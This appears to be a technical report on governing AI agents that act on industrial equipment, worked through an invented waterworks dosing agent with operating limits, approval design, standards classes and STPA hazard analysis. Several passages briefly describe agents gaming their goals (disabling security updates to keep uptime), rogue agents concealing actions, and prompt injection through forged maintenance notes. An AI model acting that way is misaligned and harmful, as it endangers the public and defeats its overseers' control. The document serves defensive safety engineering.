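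An agent that recommends actions can give people more time to respond. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents such a system for ships taking on compressed hydrogen. Ordinary sensors show only the current gas concentration, and a detailed physical simulation takes hours. The AI system estimates the size of a leak from early readings, then forecasts within seconds how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds. This lets operators act before the hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration. If it does reach that level, an independent emergency shutdown closes the valves regardless of the forecast. The researchers tested the forecasts on data from an open-ended channel in a laboratory, so their accuracy aboard a ship is unknown. Operators may also follow a bad recommendation or wait for one that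 never comes.

When an agent needs approval to act, it prepares the exact command and a person releases it, as at the Californian accelerator. A harmful command then goes through only if both the agent and the approver make a mistake. This protection is weaker if the approver sees only the agent's summary, because a request to "correct the dose for probe error" could accompany any dose. The screen should therefore show the pump, the current value and the proposed value.

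Engineers can fix a range within which an agent needs no approval. In the slow-supervisor arrangement that Du and Chan favour, a runtime filter similarly checks each model output before it takes effect. Engineers can then analyse the limits without predicting what the model will do. The arrangement fails if the limits are wrong for the day's conditions, or if the agent meets its goal in an unwanted way. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. A dosing agent told to use less chemical could hold the dose at the bottom of its range for months while the water corroded the pipes.

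An agent that acts freely chooses its own actions and, in the extreme case, its own goals. Engineers cannot foresee every situation, and such an agent might cope with one they missed. But a safety analysis has to begin with the worst thing the agent might do, and nobody could say what that is. None of the guidance from the cyber security agencies supports letting agents act freely in OT.

The owner should assign authority separately for each action. The dosing agent might read all the pH records, recommend a probe calibration and make small dose changes on its own, but have no way to change an alarm. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to classify actions by their likelihood, impact and reversibility, and to bar agents from changing their own privileges. The agencies also recommend continuous evaluation, which helps the owner decide when to extend or reduce the agent's authority.

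### The agent that restarts a water tank

An agent with few possible actions can still have considerable authority. Le and Stadler built an agent at KTH, a university in Stockholm, that defends a replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers and two controllers, each running a water tank. Every 30 seconds, the agent chooses one of seven actions: do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its address and login details, which shuts an intruder out but can interrupt the process.

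The agent, which uses reinforcement learning and no language model, bases the choice on six counts of network packets. It learned to minimise a total penalty, with 10 points for every 30-second step in which an intruder tampers with a tank, 3 for resetting a tank process and 12 for resetting the whole system. These penalties favour a quick restart. They are the same whether the tank is idle or about to overflow, because the model represents a tank only as normal or corrupted and the agent does not receive water-level readings.

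Against three types of simulated attacker, the best version performed nearly as well as one that could see the system's whole state. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent relies on a model of the intruder's behaviour to estimate how far the intruder has got, and a real defender would not have such a model. Le and Stadler say they have not yet considered operational safety, but plan to include safety constraints when they test the method on an industrial testbed.

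ASD's ACSC lists system resets among the actions that need a person's approval because mistakes can have serious consequences. But an approver would have less than 30 seconds to judge each reset before the attacker's next move. A plant could instead let the agent reset a supervisory computer alone, as long as another screen stays live, because the controllers keep running the tanks. Resetting a tank process would need either an operator's approval or an automatic check that the level and valve positions are safe for a restart.

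### How ISO and IEC classify AI near safety functions

A plant's protection system needs stricter rules than its ordinary controls. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) links IEC 61508's advice against using AI at SIL 2 and above to doubts about whether engineers could predict and verify its behaviour. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published more detailed guidance, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which contains no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition, classifies each use of AI by its relation to the safety function, which is the job that protection equipment does to reach or keep a safe state. The waterworks examples in the table are illustrations.

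| Usage level | Relation of the AI to the safety function | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | AI decides when to trip the pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | AI checks the trip's pH probe for faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | AI writes the logic of the trip |
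| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | AI helps engineers review a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The agent sets the dose, and bad doses make the trip act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | AI drafts a monthly report from copied data |

A second scale describes the technology. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional verification methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. One product can include more than one class, since the ordinary software libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

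Existing risk reduction methods suffice for any class at level D and for Class I at every level. For Class III at levels A1 to C, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published their report. A language model that sets a dose most plausibly belongs to Class III at level C. The owner therefore cannot count the agent's good record as protection. The owner has to assume that the agent will sometimes write a harmful set-point, and has to rely on separate equipment to stop the harm.

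The boundary between levels C and D is hard to apply. Flehmig and colleagues put their hydrogen system at level D because the emergency shutdown works independently. But ISO and IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The hydrogen forecasts seem closer to level C, because operators would use them to avoid shutdowns. Suppliers have an incentive to choose D, so a buyer should ask for the reasoning behind the classification.

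At levels A1 to C, the classification allows only AI that finished learning before it went into service, while level D permits learning during operation. An agent that keeps notes in its memory can change its behaviour without retraining, so a cautious owner would treat such memory as learning and have someone review or clear it.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should turn this guidance into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing general safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and for AI that helps design safety functions. Engineers will have to use it together with existing safety standards. Part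 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is not finished. The comment period for the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the standard as under development in October. A supplier who claims compliance with TS 22440 today can only be claiming compliance with a draft.

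### Writing the operating limits

Operating limits define "act within limits" in terms that engineers can check. A useful set specifies the variables the agent may change, the allowed range and rate of change for each, the plant states in which the agent may act, and the conditions for handing back control. For the invented waterworks, the limits might look like this.

| Limit | Illustrative value |
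|---|---|
| Permitted variables | The dose set-point of the sodium hydroxide pump, and nothing else |
| Range | 4 to 12 milligrams per litre |
| Rate of change | At most 1 milligram per litre in an hour and 3 in any 24 hours |
| Plant states | Normal running only: usual water source, flow of 0.5 to 1.2 million litres an hour, two pH probes within 0.2 of each other, nobody working on the dosing line |
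| Handing back control | Any of those conditions fails, the agent misses two settings in a row, or it makes three requests outside its limits in a day |

The range catches large errors, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns 8.0 into 80. The rate limits contain smaller errors that repeat. If the agent wrongly estimated that the water was too acidic and kept raising the dose from 8 milligrams per litre, the hourly limit alone would let it reach 12 in four hours. The daily limit would stop it at 11 on the first day, leaving time for a laboratory sample to reveal the mistake.

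Plant states matter because a dose that is safe in one state can be harmful in another. If the works switches to a source that is naturally more alkaline, 12 milligrams per litre may be too much. Limits on the set-point also work only if the pump delivers the intended dose. If the flow meter reads double the true flow, the pump will inject twice the intended dose even though the set-point is within its limits.

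The conditions for handing back control should depend on measurements from outside the agent. Referring uncertain cases to a person, as ASD's ACSC advises, works only when the agent detects its own uncertainty. Engineers also need to decide what takes over from the agent. Du and Chan's scheme holds the last dose when a call to the model fails, which suits a short interruption. If the agent has just written a harmful value, holding it prolongs the harm, so the waterworks should switch to a fixed dose that its engineers have already tested.

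A check outside the agent has to enforce these limits, since a model can misread its instructions or an attacker can override them.

### One-way data flow

The network can hold an agent to the lower degrees of authority if the plant only pushes data out to the AI. If that data must reach the business network, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend one-way transfer through an intermediate store whose contents the owner can audit. The strictest version is a data diode, a link with a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker who took over the agent would have no path back to the plant through that link.

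One-way flow out of the plant suits an agent that only reads or recommends, since a person can carry its advice back to the control room. That advice can still be unsound, because an attacker's text in a maintenance note can pass out through the diode and distort it. An agent that acts on the plant needs some path into it. The waterworks could keep that path narrow by accepting one number an hour for one named set-point and rejecting everything else.

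### Google's cooling system

Google's data centres show how a company can move from approving a system's recommendations to setting limits on what it may do. In 2016 its AI subsidiary DeepMind announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At first the system made recommendations and operators decided whether to apply them, but the operators found that this took too much effort and supervision.

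DeepMind and Google described the next version in *Safety-First AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control* (2018). Every five minutes, the system took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose those that would save the most within the safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and the local control system checked the chosen actions against the operators' limits. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and conventional rules would take over. Average energy savings rose from about 12% at launch to around 30% some months later.

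The method has since moved beyond Google's own buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a later system at two other facilities with the equipment maker Trane and cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. They list staying within the constraints as one of the main difficulties. Jim Gao, who led the original work, co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control to industrial plants.

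This is good evidence that AI can act within limits on real equipment and save energy, but it is weaker evidence for the waterworks. Google's system used no language model, took measurements rather than free text as input, and could fall back on proven rules. Overheated servers are also much less harmful than caustic water in people's homes, and the published savings do not show how often the constraints prevented a dangerous action.

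### Human approval has a failure rate

Human approval can fail, though owners often treat it as the safe choice because a person has the final word. Safety engineers commonly assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, even with training and enough time. An approver is in a worse position because no alarm marks the harmful request.

Approval also takes time. The approver must notice the request, understand it, check it against other information and answer before the process moves on. An hour between doses is usually enough, but a lone operator dealing with a burst pipe at night may not look at the request. The system therefore needs a rule for unanswered requests. At the waterworks, they should expire and leave the current dose unchanged.

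Alarms also compete for the operator's attention. In the last eleven minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI add to this load and advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

People also trust automation too much once it has worked well. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students without an aid. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, although other instruments showed it was wrong. Trained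 plant operators may do better than students, but years of working with a system that is usually right may also lead them to trust it too much.

Rare targets are even harder to detect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

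Relying on automation for a long time can weaken the knowledge that an approver needs. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. Similarly, a waterworks operator who only approves doses could remember how to turn the pump down but forget how to tell that the dose is wrong. To preserve that judgement, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

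### What approval would add at the waterworks

Suppose a person must approve each of the agent's 8,760 doses a year, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The approver would see a harmful request about once every 14 months. If each check took a minute, they would spend 146 hours a year on approvals.

Suppose also that the approver wrongly rejects 1% of good requests and catches 70% of harmful ones, which is the share of tools that Wolfe's volunteers found when one image in a hundred contained a tool. The approver would reject about 88 good doses a year and 0.6 harmful ones, so only about one rejection in 140 would be right. The approver would soon learn that objecting is nearly always a mistake, so a catch rate of 70% is optimistic.

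It is even more optimistic for the error that matters most here. If the agent has misread the note about the pH probe, the approver's screen will show the same low pH and a sensible-looking request to raise the dose, so the approver would make the same mistake as the agent.

A better arrangement lets the agent make small changes within its limits and sends only unusual requests to a person. If one request in 100 is unusual, and these include nine-tenths of the harmful ones, the approver would see about 88 requests a year, of which roughly one in 110 would be harmful. Spending five minutes on each would take about seven hours a year. An approver who caught 70% of the harmful requests they saw would stop 63% of all harmful set-points. Someone who checked every dose would have to catch more than 63% to do better, with one minute for each check and only one harmful request every 14 months.

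The five minutes are useful only if the approver has independent evidence. The screen should show readings from a second pH probe that the agent does not use, the latest laboratory sample, and the original text of any note that influenced the dose. People can also make a more valuable decision earlier, by approving the limits in a calm daytime meeting with the plant's engineers.

The owner can also measure what share of harmful requests the approvers catch. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and to see what they miss. The waterworks could similarly mix invented harmful requests with the real ones, block the invented ones from reaching the pump, and record how many the approvers reject. One test a week would give about 50 results a year. If approvers approve half of the invented requests, the owner should assume that approval stops half of the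 harmful requests that reach a person.

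## Finding the hazards

The operating limits for the dosing agent guard against errors that an engineer would think of quickly, such as a misplaced decimal point. The owner can look for less obvious errors in two ways. AI specialists usually start from a list of known AI risks and ask which could occur at the plant. Safety engineers start from the harm, here over-dosed water reaching homes, and work back to its possible causes.

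### What the lists contain

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, count at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk. They find that almost all name risks without showing how to test a real system for any of them. The owner cannot work through 74 lists, but five well-known ones give a fair idea of what is available.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of more than 1,700 risks collected from other taxonomies. It classifies each risk by whether a person or the AI causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. It also sorts the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains include misinformation, privacy and security, and failures of the AI system itself. If the dosing agent misread a technician's note and raised the dose, the repository's labels would be AI-caused, unintentional, post-deployment, and lack of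 capability or robustness. A chatbot's arithmetic error would get the same labels, so they don't help an engineer decide what to do about the pump.

Four of the twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile matter at the waterworks: confabulation (the model confidently states something false), human-AI configuration (people trust the system too much or use it badly), information security, and problems introduced by a supplier's model, data or software. The other eight concern weapons information, violent or hateful content, obscene content, privacy, environmental impact, bias, the integrity of public information, and intellectual property.

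The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software weaknesses, has a top ten for AI agents. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say that the entries respond to actual incidents. The list includes hidden instructions that hijack an agent's goal, misuse of legitimate tools, leaked credentials, poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, and "rogue agents" that conceal what they do or act on their own initiative. The incidents they name all happened in software, including one in which an office assistant leaked data after reading a hidden prompt.

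CISA and its partners list ten risks of AI in OT and the effect of each on a plant. The risks are cyber attack, poor data, model drift (a model becoming less accurate as conditions change), lack of explainability, false alarms, regulatory compliance, dependency on AI, interoperability with older equipment, complexity, and unreliability. The agencies name a safety effect for every risk except interoperability and dependency. Omitting one for dependency is odd, because their description of that risk warns that operators may miss critical safety information.

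The joint guidance on agents from ASD's ACSC and its partners sorts risks into five classes:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than its job requires.
- **Design and configuration:** the owner sets the system up insecurely, for instance with poor separation between agents.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or follows an attacker's instructions.
- **Structural:** a failure spreads through connected agents and tools.
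- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct which part of the system caused an action.

The agencies illustrate each of the five classes with an invented scenario set in office IT, in work such as procurement, customer support and software updates.

| List | Entries | What it sorts by | Entries about AI deciding what industrial equipment does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 24 subdomains | Cause and domain | None at this level, though some individual risks concern machines such as self-driving cars |
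| NIST generative AI profile | 12 risks | Type of risk | None |
| OWASP agentic top ten | 10 entries | Type of attack or failure | None |
| Joint OT principles | 10 risks | Type of risk to a plant | 1 (reliability); 8 name a safety effect |
| Joint agentic guidance | 5 classes | Where in the agent system the risk arises | None |

That is one entry in 61, but such hazards are not necessarily rare. These lists draw largely on published research and incidents, and few plants have let an agent act on equipment, so there has been little to publish.

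### Applying the lists to the dosing agent

An engineer who reads the lists with the dosing agent in mind will still find several relevant hazards. Maintenance notes expose the agent to prompt injection. The agent might invent a laboratory result and choose a dose based on it. If the software that writes the dose can also change an alarm threshold, the agent has more permissions than it needs.

The guidance on agents also describes a "confused deputy", a trusted program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. At the waterworks, a contractor may be allowed to enter maintenance notes but not to operate the pump. If an agent reads those notes and sets the dose, the contractor can influence the pump through the agent, even unintentionally.

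Some software checks permissions only once, at start-up, and ASD's ACSC warns that an attacker can exploit an out-of-date authorisation. This is more serious in a plant than in an office, because an out-of-date authorisation can hurt someone even without an attacker. If an agent receives permission at six in the morning to change the dose and a technician opens the dosing line at ten, the agent still has that permission. The system therefore needs to check the state of the plant before every command.

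### Singapore's framework

A list of hazards can also depend on the agent. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. An organisation first describes its agent under three headings. Components are an individual agent's language model, tools, instructions and memory. Design covers how agents connect to one another, who may access what, and how people monitor the system. Capabilities are what the agent can do on its own, and the framework lists 13, including planning, delegating to other agents, running code and making payments.

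A risk belongs in the organisation's register if it comes from one of these elements and leads to at least one of nine kinds of hazard. It must also happen because the agent fails, an outsider manipulates the agent, or a tool or resource malfunctions. Khoo and colleagues supply a draft register of 46 risks with recommended controls. The organisation scores each relevant risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, sets aside those below a threshold it chooses, and applies the controls for the rest. For an invented research assistant, ten risks and 17 controls remain.

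This improves on a fixed list because it leaves out payment risks for an agent that cannot make payments. The dosing agent works alone and can plan, handle data (the notes and sensor records) and use a programmatic interface (to write the dose), so 22 of the 46 entries apply. One is poisoned memory, which covers accidents as well as attacks. For example, the agent could keep correcting for a faulty probe after a technician has replaced it.

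However, operating physical equipment is not among the 13 capabilities. The framework mentions "controlling devices" only as an example of tool use, and the programmatic interface entry treats the pump like any other software that accepts a command. Only one of the nine kinds of hazard mentions physical harm, and it describes this as a danger to users, which excludes people who drink the tap water but don't use the dosing agent.

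The waterworks could add a capability such as "change a physical process", and Khoo and colleagues expect organisations to keep extending the register. But they suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support, which would exclude most hazards of an arrangement that hardly any plant has tried. The scoring threshold can also exclude rare, severe events. For the research assistant, a risk had to score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so under the same threshold an overdose that scored 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood would be left out. Khoo and colleagues say they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically, so nobody knows how many hazards its users find or miss.

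### Working back from the harm

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), and Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains how to use it on real projects. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of component failures. STPA treats it as a failure to keep a system under adequate control, as *RL-STPA* (2026) explains. The dosing agent can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended, which is the reason Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) give for applying STPA to AI systems in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

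The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes people want to prevent. At the waterworks, the loss is injury from over-dosed water. The team then names the hazards, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines as system states that lead to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions outside the system. Here the hazard is over-dosed water leaving the works. In the worst case, nobody notices the taste or tests the water in time, so the team must not count on either happening.

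Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint that over-dosed water must not leave the works. This leads to a more detailed constraint that the works must detect and hold back any over-dosed water that forms.

Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The table describes an example for the waterworks. It leaves out the independent trip, because the team is trying to learn what the trip would have to stop.

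| Controller | Controls | By | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant engineers | The agent | Setting its operating limits and access | Records of doses, incident reports |
| Operators | The agent and the pump | Switching the agent off, setting a dose by hand | Control-room screen, laboratory samples |
| AI agent | The pump's controller | Writing a dose set-point every hour | pH readings from the site archive, technicians' notes, its own memory |
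| Pump's controller | The pump | Matching the pump's output to the water flow | Flow meter |

### Four ways a dose can be unsafe

The team then asks how each command in the structure could lead to the hazard. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) lists four possibilities. A controller may fail to give a command that the system needs, or give one that causes the hazard. It may give a command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may also stop a command too soon or continue it too long.

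The same command can be safe at one moment and dangerous at another, so the team has to record the circumstances. In a teaching example from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a computer runs a chemical reactor that needs cooling water while a catalyst flows in. Closing the water valve is a normal command, but it is unsafe while the catalyst valve is open. A full description includes the controller, the type of error, the command and the context. An example for the waterworks is "the agent gives a higher dose when the water is already alkaline enough".

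| Type of error | Example at the waterworks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | On a sunny afternoon, algae make the source water more alkaline, and the agent leaves the dose alone | The morning's dose is now too high |
| Given wrongly | The agent takes a note that a pH probe reads low to mean that it reads high, and raises the dose | Water that was alkaline enough receives more alkali |
| Wrong timing | At 14:00 the agent correctly decides to cut the dose, but the command reaches the pump at 14:50 | At a million litres an hour, about 830,000 litres leave with the old dose |
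| Wrong duration | After heavy rain the works adds more of a chemical that clears the water and makes it acidic, so the agent rightly raises the dose. The rain chemical then returns to normal, but calls to the model fail and the pump keeps the higher dose | A dose that was correct for an hour is too high for the next two |

An agent writes a set-point in an instant, but the pump acts on that value until another replaces it. The duration of a set-point therefore matters, as it would for a continuous command.

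The "not given" row exposes a flaw in the illustrative operating limits, which cap both increases and cuts at 3 milligrams per litre a day. If the source water quickly turned alkaline and the dose had to fall from 10 to 5, the agent could not make the full cut that day, even if it read every sensor correctly. Too little sodium hydroxide harms the pipes only over months, so the owner should restrict increases and let the agent cut the dose quickly. An engineer who considered only the agent's possible mistakes would probably miss this hazard, because the limit causes it even when the agent acts correctly.

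### Causes

The last question is why a controller would give each unsafe command, or why a safe command would have no effect. Barrett and colleagues offer prompts for answering this in systems that contain AI. The prompts cover how the controller decides, its model of the process, the process itself, the actuators, the sensors, and any delays. Applying them to the dosing agent identifies three hazards that could occur without breaching any of the illustrative operating limits.

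The first involves a stale sensor reading. The agent takes its pH values from the site archive, which may go on supplying the last values it received if it loses its connection to the probes. The two probes still appear to agree within 0.2, so the limits detect no fault. If the frozen value is slightly too acidic, the agent raises the dose, sees no change, and raises it again, and the rate limits only slow the increase.

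A delay can also cause an overdose. If the agent uses a model in a supplier's cloud and the service is slow, each hourly setting can arrive nearly an hour late, even if the dose was correct. The limits return control to conventional equipment when the agent misses two settings in a row, but they don't count a late setting as missed.

Two controllers can also work against each other. Suppose an older controller at the waterworks holds the pH at 8.0 by adding carbon dioxide, which makes water more acidic. The agent aims for 8.2, so it raises the alkali dose. The older controller responds with more gas, and the pH returns to 8.0. By the second day the agent has reached its ceiling of 12 milligrams per litre, yet the pH looks normal and both controllers are working as designed. When the gas cylinder then runs empty, nothing neutralises the extra alkali, and the limit on changes prevents the agent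 from cutting the dose quickly.

The team turns each finding into a requirement. For the frozen archive, the requirement might be that the agent must not raise the dose on a reading more than ten minutes old, so the probe itself must time-stamp every reading. To guard against late commands, each command could carry an expiry time, after which the pump's controller refuses it. To prevent conflicting control of pH, the owner has to give one controller sole responsibility for it.

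STPA takes a lot of labour, and asking four questions about every command produces a long table that mixes trivial entries with lethal ones and doesn't show how likely any of them is. *RL-STPA* also points out that STPA's steps suit engineered components better than neural networks, whose control policies engineers cannot read line by line. A team can establish that the agent might wrongly raise the dose and trace some of the reasons, but it cannot list every combination of words in a note that would make a language model do so.

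### Comparing the results

| Hazard at the waterworks | From the lists | From process analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A forged note tells the agent to raise the dose | Found, as prompt injection | Only the wrong dose, without the mechanism |
| The agent invents a laboratory result | Found, as confabulation | Only as a false picture of the process |
| The agent can change alarms as well as doses | Found, as excess privilege | Found if the diagram includes every command the software allows |
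| The supplier changes the model | Found, as a supply-chain risk | Found only if the supplier is on the diagram |
| A correct dose arrives too late | Missing from all five lists | Found |
| The archive repeats an old sensor reading | Hinted at under poor data, which mostly concerns training | Found |
| The agent and another controller work against each other | Missing | Found |
| A temporary dose stays in force too long | Missing | Found |
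| The limits block an urgent cut in the dose | Missing | Found |

CISA and its partners leave delay off their list of ten risks, but they warn elsewhere in their principles that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT. An engineer who worked only from the list would miss this warning.

The lists handle hazards that depend on circumstances poorly. "Tool misuse" covers both a harmful dose and a deleted file, and no entry can specify that a dose of 10 is right in the morning but wrong by mid-afternoon. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that security taxonomies have a related weakness. They group threats by type of attack, so a designer cannot tell which part of the agent needs the defence. Chu instead proposes seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and also classifies threats by how long they take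 to act. But the survey excludes the physical security of hardware, so the layers do not cover the plant.

Process analysis is weak on attackers and on the peculiarities of language models. The control diagram shows a technician's note as feedback to the agent, so an engineer will ask whether the note might be missing, wrong or out of date, but may never ask whether it could give the agent an order. Prompt injection turns feedback into a command, and an engineer who has not read the AI lists has little reason to expect that. An attacker is also a controller missing from the team's diagram, and 2026 laboratory tests by the consultancy Booz Allen showed that frontier AI models can operate unfamiliar industrial equipment (Townsend, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, 2026).

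### When there is more than one agent

Suppose the waterworks adds a second agent that tidies technicians' notes. A technician writes that the probe "has read low since cleaning, true value about 0.4 higher". The second agent shortens this to "low pH at probe since cleaning", and the dosing agent raises the dose. Neither agent broke a rule, and no attacker was involved.

The lists do cover this kind of failure. OWASP includes cascading failures, GovTech's register has entries for feedback loops and errors that spread between agents, and ASD's ACSC warns that one agent may accept another's invented output as true. But none of these entries would lead an engineer to the shortened note, because the danger comes from one lost detail about one probe.

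STPA can find the hazard if the diagram shows the second agent and the messages between the two. But the team's analysis from before the second agent arrived is out of date, and the system may change again without anyone deciding to change it, since some agents can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. Barrett and colleagues say that their prompts do not yet fully address systems with several AI agents. The waterworks can keep its diagram accurate for longer by barring its agents from creating others.

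Few studies address slow failures between agents. Chu sorted 116 papers by layer and by how long the threat takes to act, placing some papers in more than one category. Only 6.3% of the assignments concerned slow threats in the layers for coordination between agents, outside suppliers and governance, although Chu judges that the most severe threats are there. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact share is uncertain, but it would still be small if some papers were sorted wrongly. At a waterworks, a slow threat might be a false statement that enters an agent's memory in March and alters a dose in May.

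### Joining the two methods

The plant's engineers should do the process analysis first, because it ties every later finding to a physical harm. They can then use the AI lists to look for causes. At each arrow that enters or leaves the agent on the diagram, the team reads the entries and asks whether any could produce one of the unsafe commands. At the arrow for technicians' notes, the OWASP list prompts the team to ask about hidden instructions, which the engineers had not considered. The process engineers need to work with someone who knows language models, since many of the entries mean little to a person who has never seen a model fail.

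The team also works in the other direction, checking whether each list entry could lead to over-dosed water. Some entries that look like pure IT problems can do so. GovTech's register includes the risk that an agent overloads a database with inefficient queries, which Khoo and colleagues class as a security risk. At the waterworks, the database is the archive of sensor readings. An agent that queries it too often could slow it down and then set the dose from out-of-date readings. If the team finds no way that an entry could cause over-dosing, as with a leak of personal data from a maintenance record, it passes the risk to the people who handle IT security and privacy.

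Galdon Clavell and colleagues show how to separate a listed risk from the mechanisms that produce it and attach a measurement to each mechanism. Their example is a model that leaks personal data from its context. GPT-4 disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials with no prompting towards it, in 51% after one example of a model doing so, and in 84% after three. Averaging these rates would have hidden how quickly the protection weakened. The measurement for a forged maintenance note could be the share of trials in which the agent changes the dose, with forgeries that range from clumsy to expert.

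A language model can reduce the labour of the process analysis by drafting parts of it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that the drafting tool itself affects safety, and applies STPA to such a tool. The analysis found hazards that engineers do not usually look for, including an unlogged call to the model, results from different model versions mixed together in the record, and a tampered plant description that steered the whole analysis. If the waterworks uses such a tool, one of its engineers should walk the dosing line with the control diagram and check that every probe, valve and controller on the diagram exists and that none is missing from it.

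## Estimating the risk

The waterworks' hazard analysis lists ways the agent could over-dose the water, but it doesn't show which are worth spending money to prevent. To judge that, the owner has to estimate how often over-dosed water would reach homes and decide how often is too often. Specialists in AI governance usually give a system a score and sort it into a tier, while process engineers calculate a frequency by multiplication and compare it with a target. In 2026 two researchers proposed a formula that applies the same kind of multiplication to AI in general.

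### Scoring the agent

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is a recent example of scoring. It is unrelated to GovTech's framework, also abbreviated ARC. The user gives an agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions. The table shows what earns a 3, with illustrative scores for the dosing agent.

| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Dosing agent |
|---|---|---|
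| Autonomy | No real-time human oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 3 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute | 3 |
| System reach | Other domains or third parties' systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | Effects on the whole enterprise or the public | 3 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 3 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 3 |
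| Control authority | Command of a fleet of other agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Harm from combining data across sessions | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Many tools or outside routes for data to leave | 1 |

The scores total 25, an average of 2.08, but the average hardly affects the agent's risk tier. An agent goes into Tier 3 (high risk) if any dimension scores 3 or if people can only observe it. It goes into Tier 1 only if every dimension scores 1. The dosing agent has five 3s, so Liu and colleagues would recommend controls such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators.

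Liu and colleagues let the highest score decide because adding the scores can mislead. The scores are ranks, and adding them assumes that the steps between ranks are all the same size. Adding also lets a good score on one dimension offset a bad score on another, so limited access to data could offset the risk of an irreversible action. In their illustrations, a physical agent such as a surgical robot totals 23, and an agent that calls outside software tools totals 25. Three of the twelve dimensions concern data. Without those three, the physical agent would score higher, 19 to 18, so the order depends on how many data dimensions the designers included. Liu and colleagues say that the framework currently works best for financial services and healthcare.

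Their rule prevents averaging from hiding a high score, but it puts four of their seven types of agent in the top tier, including both the surgical robot and a question-answering system that reads regulated records.

None of the twelve dimensions covers how often the agent makes a mistake. The dosing agent would score 25 whether it wrote a harmful set-point every day or once a century, and probably with or without an automatic trip on the pump. A company with dozens of agents can use the tiers to decide which to analyse first, but the waterworks can't use them to decide whether its protection is good enough.

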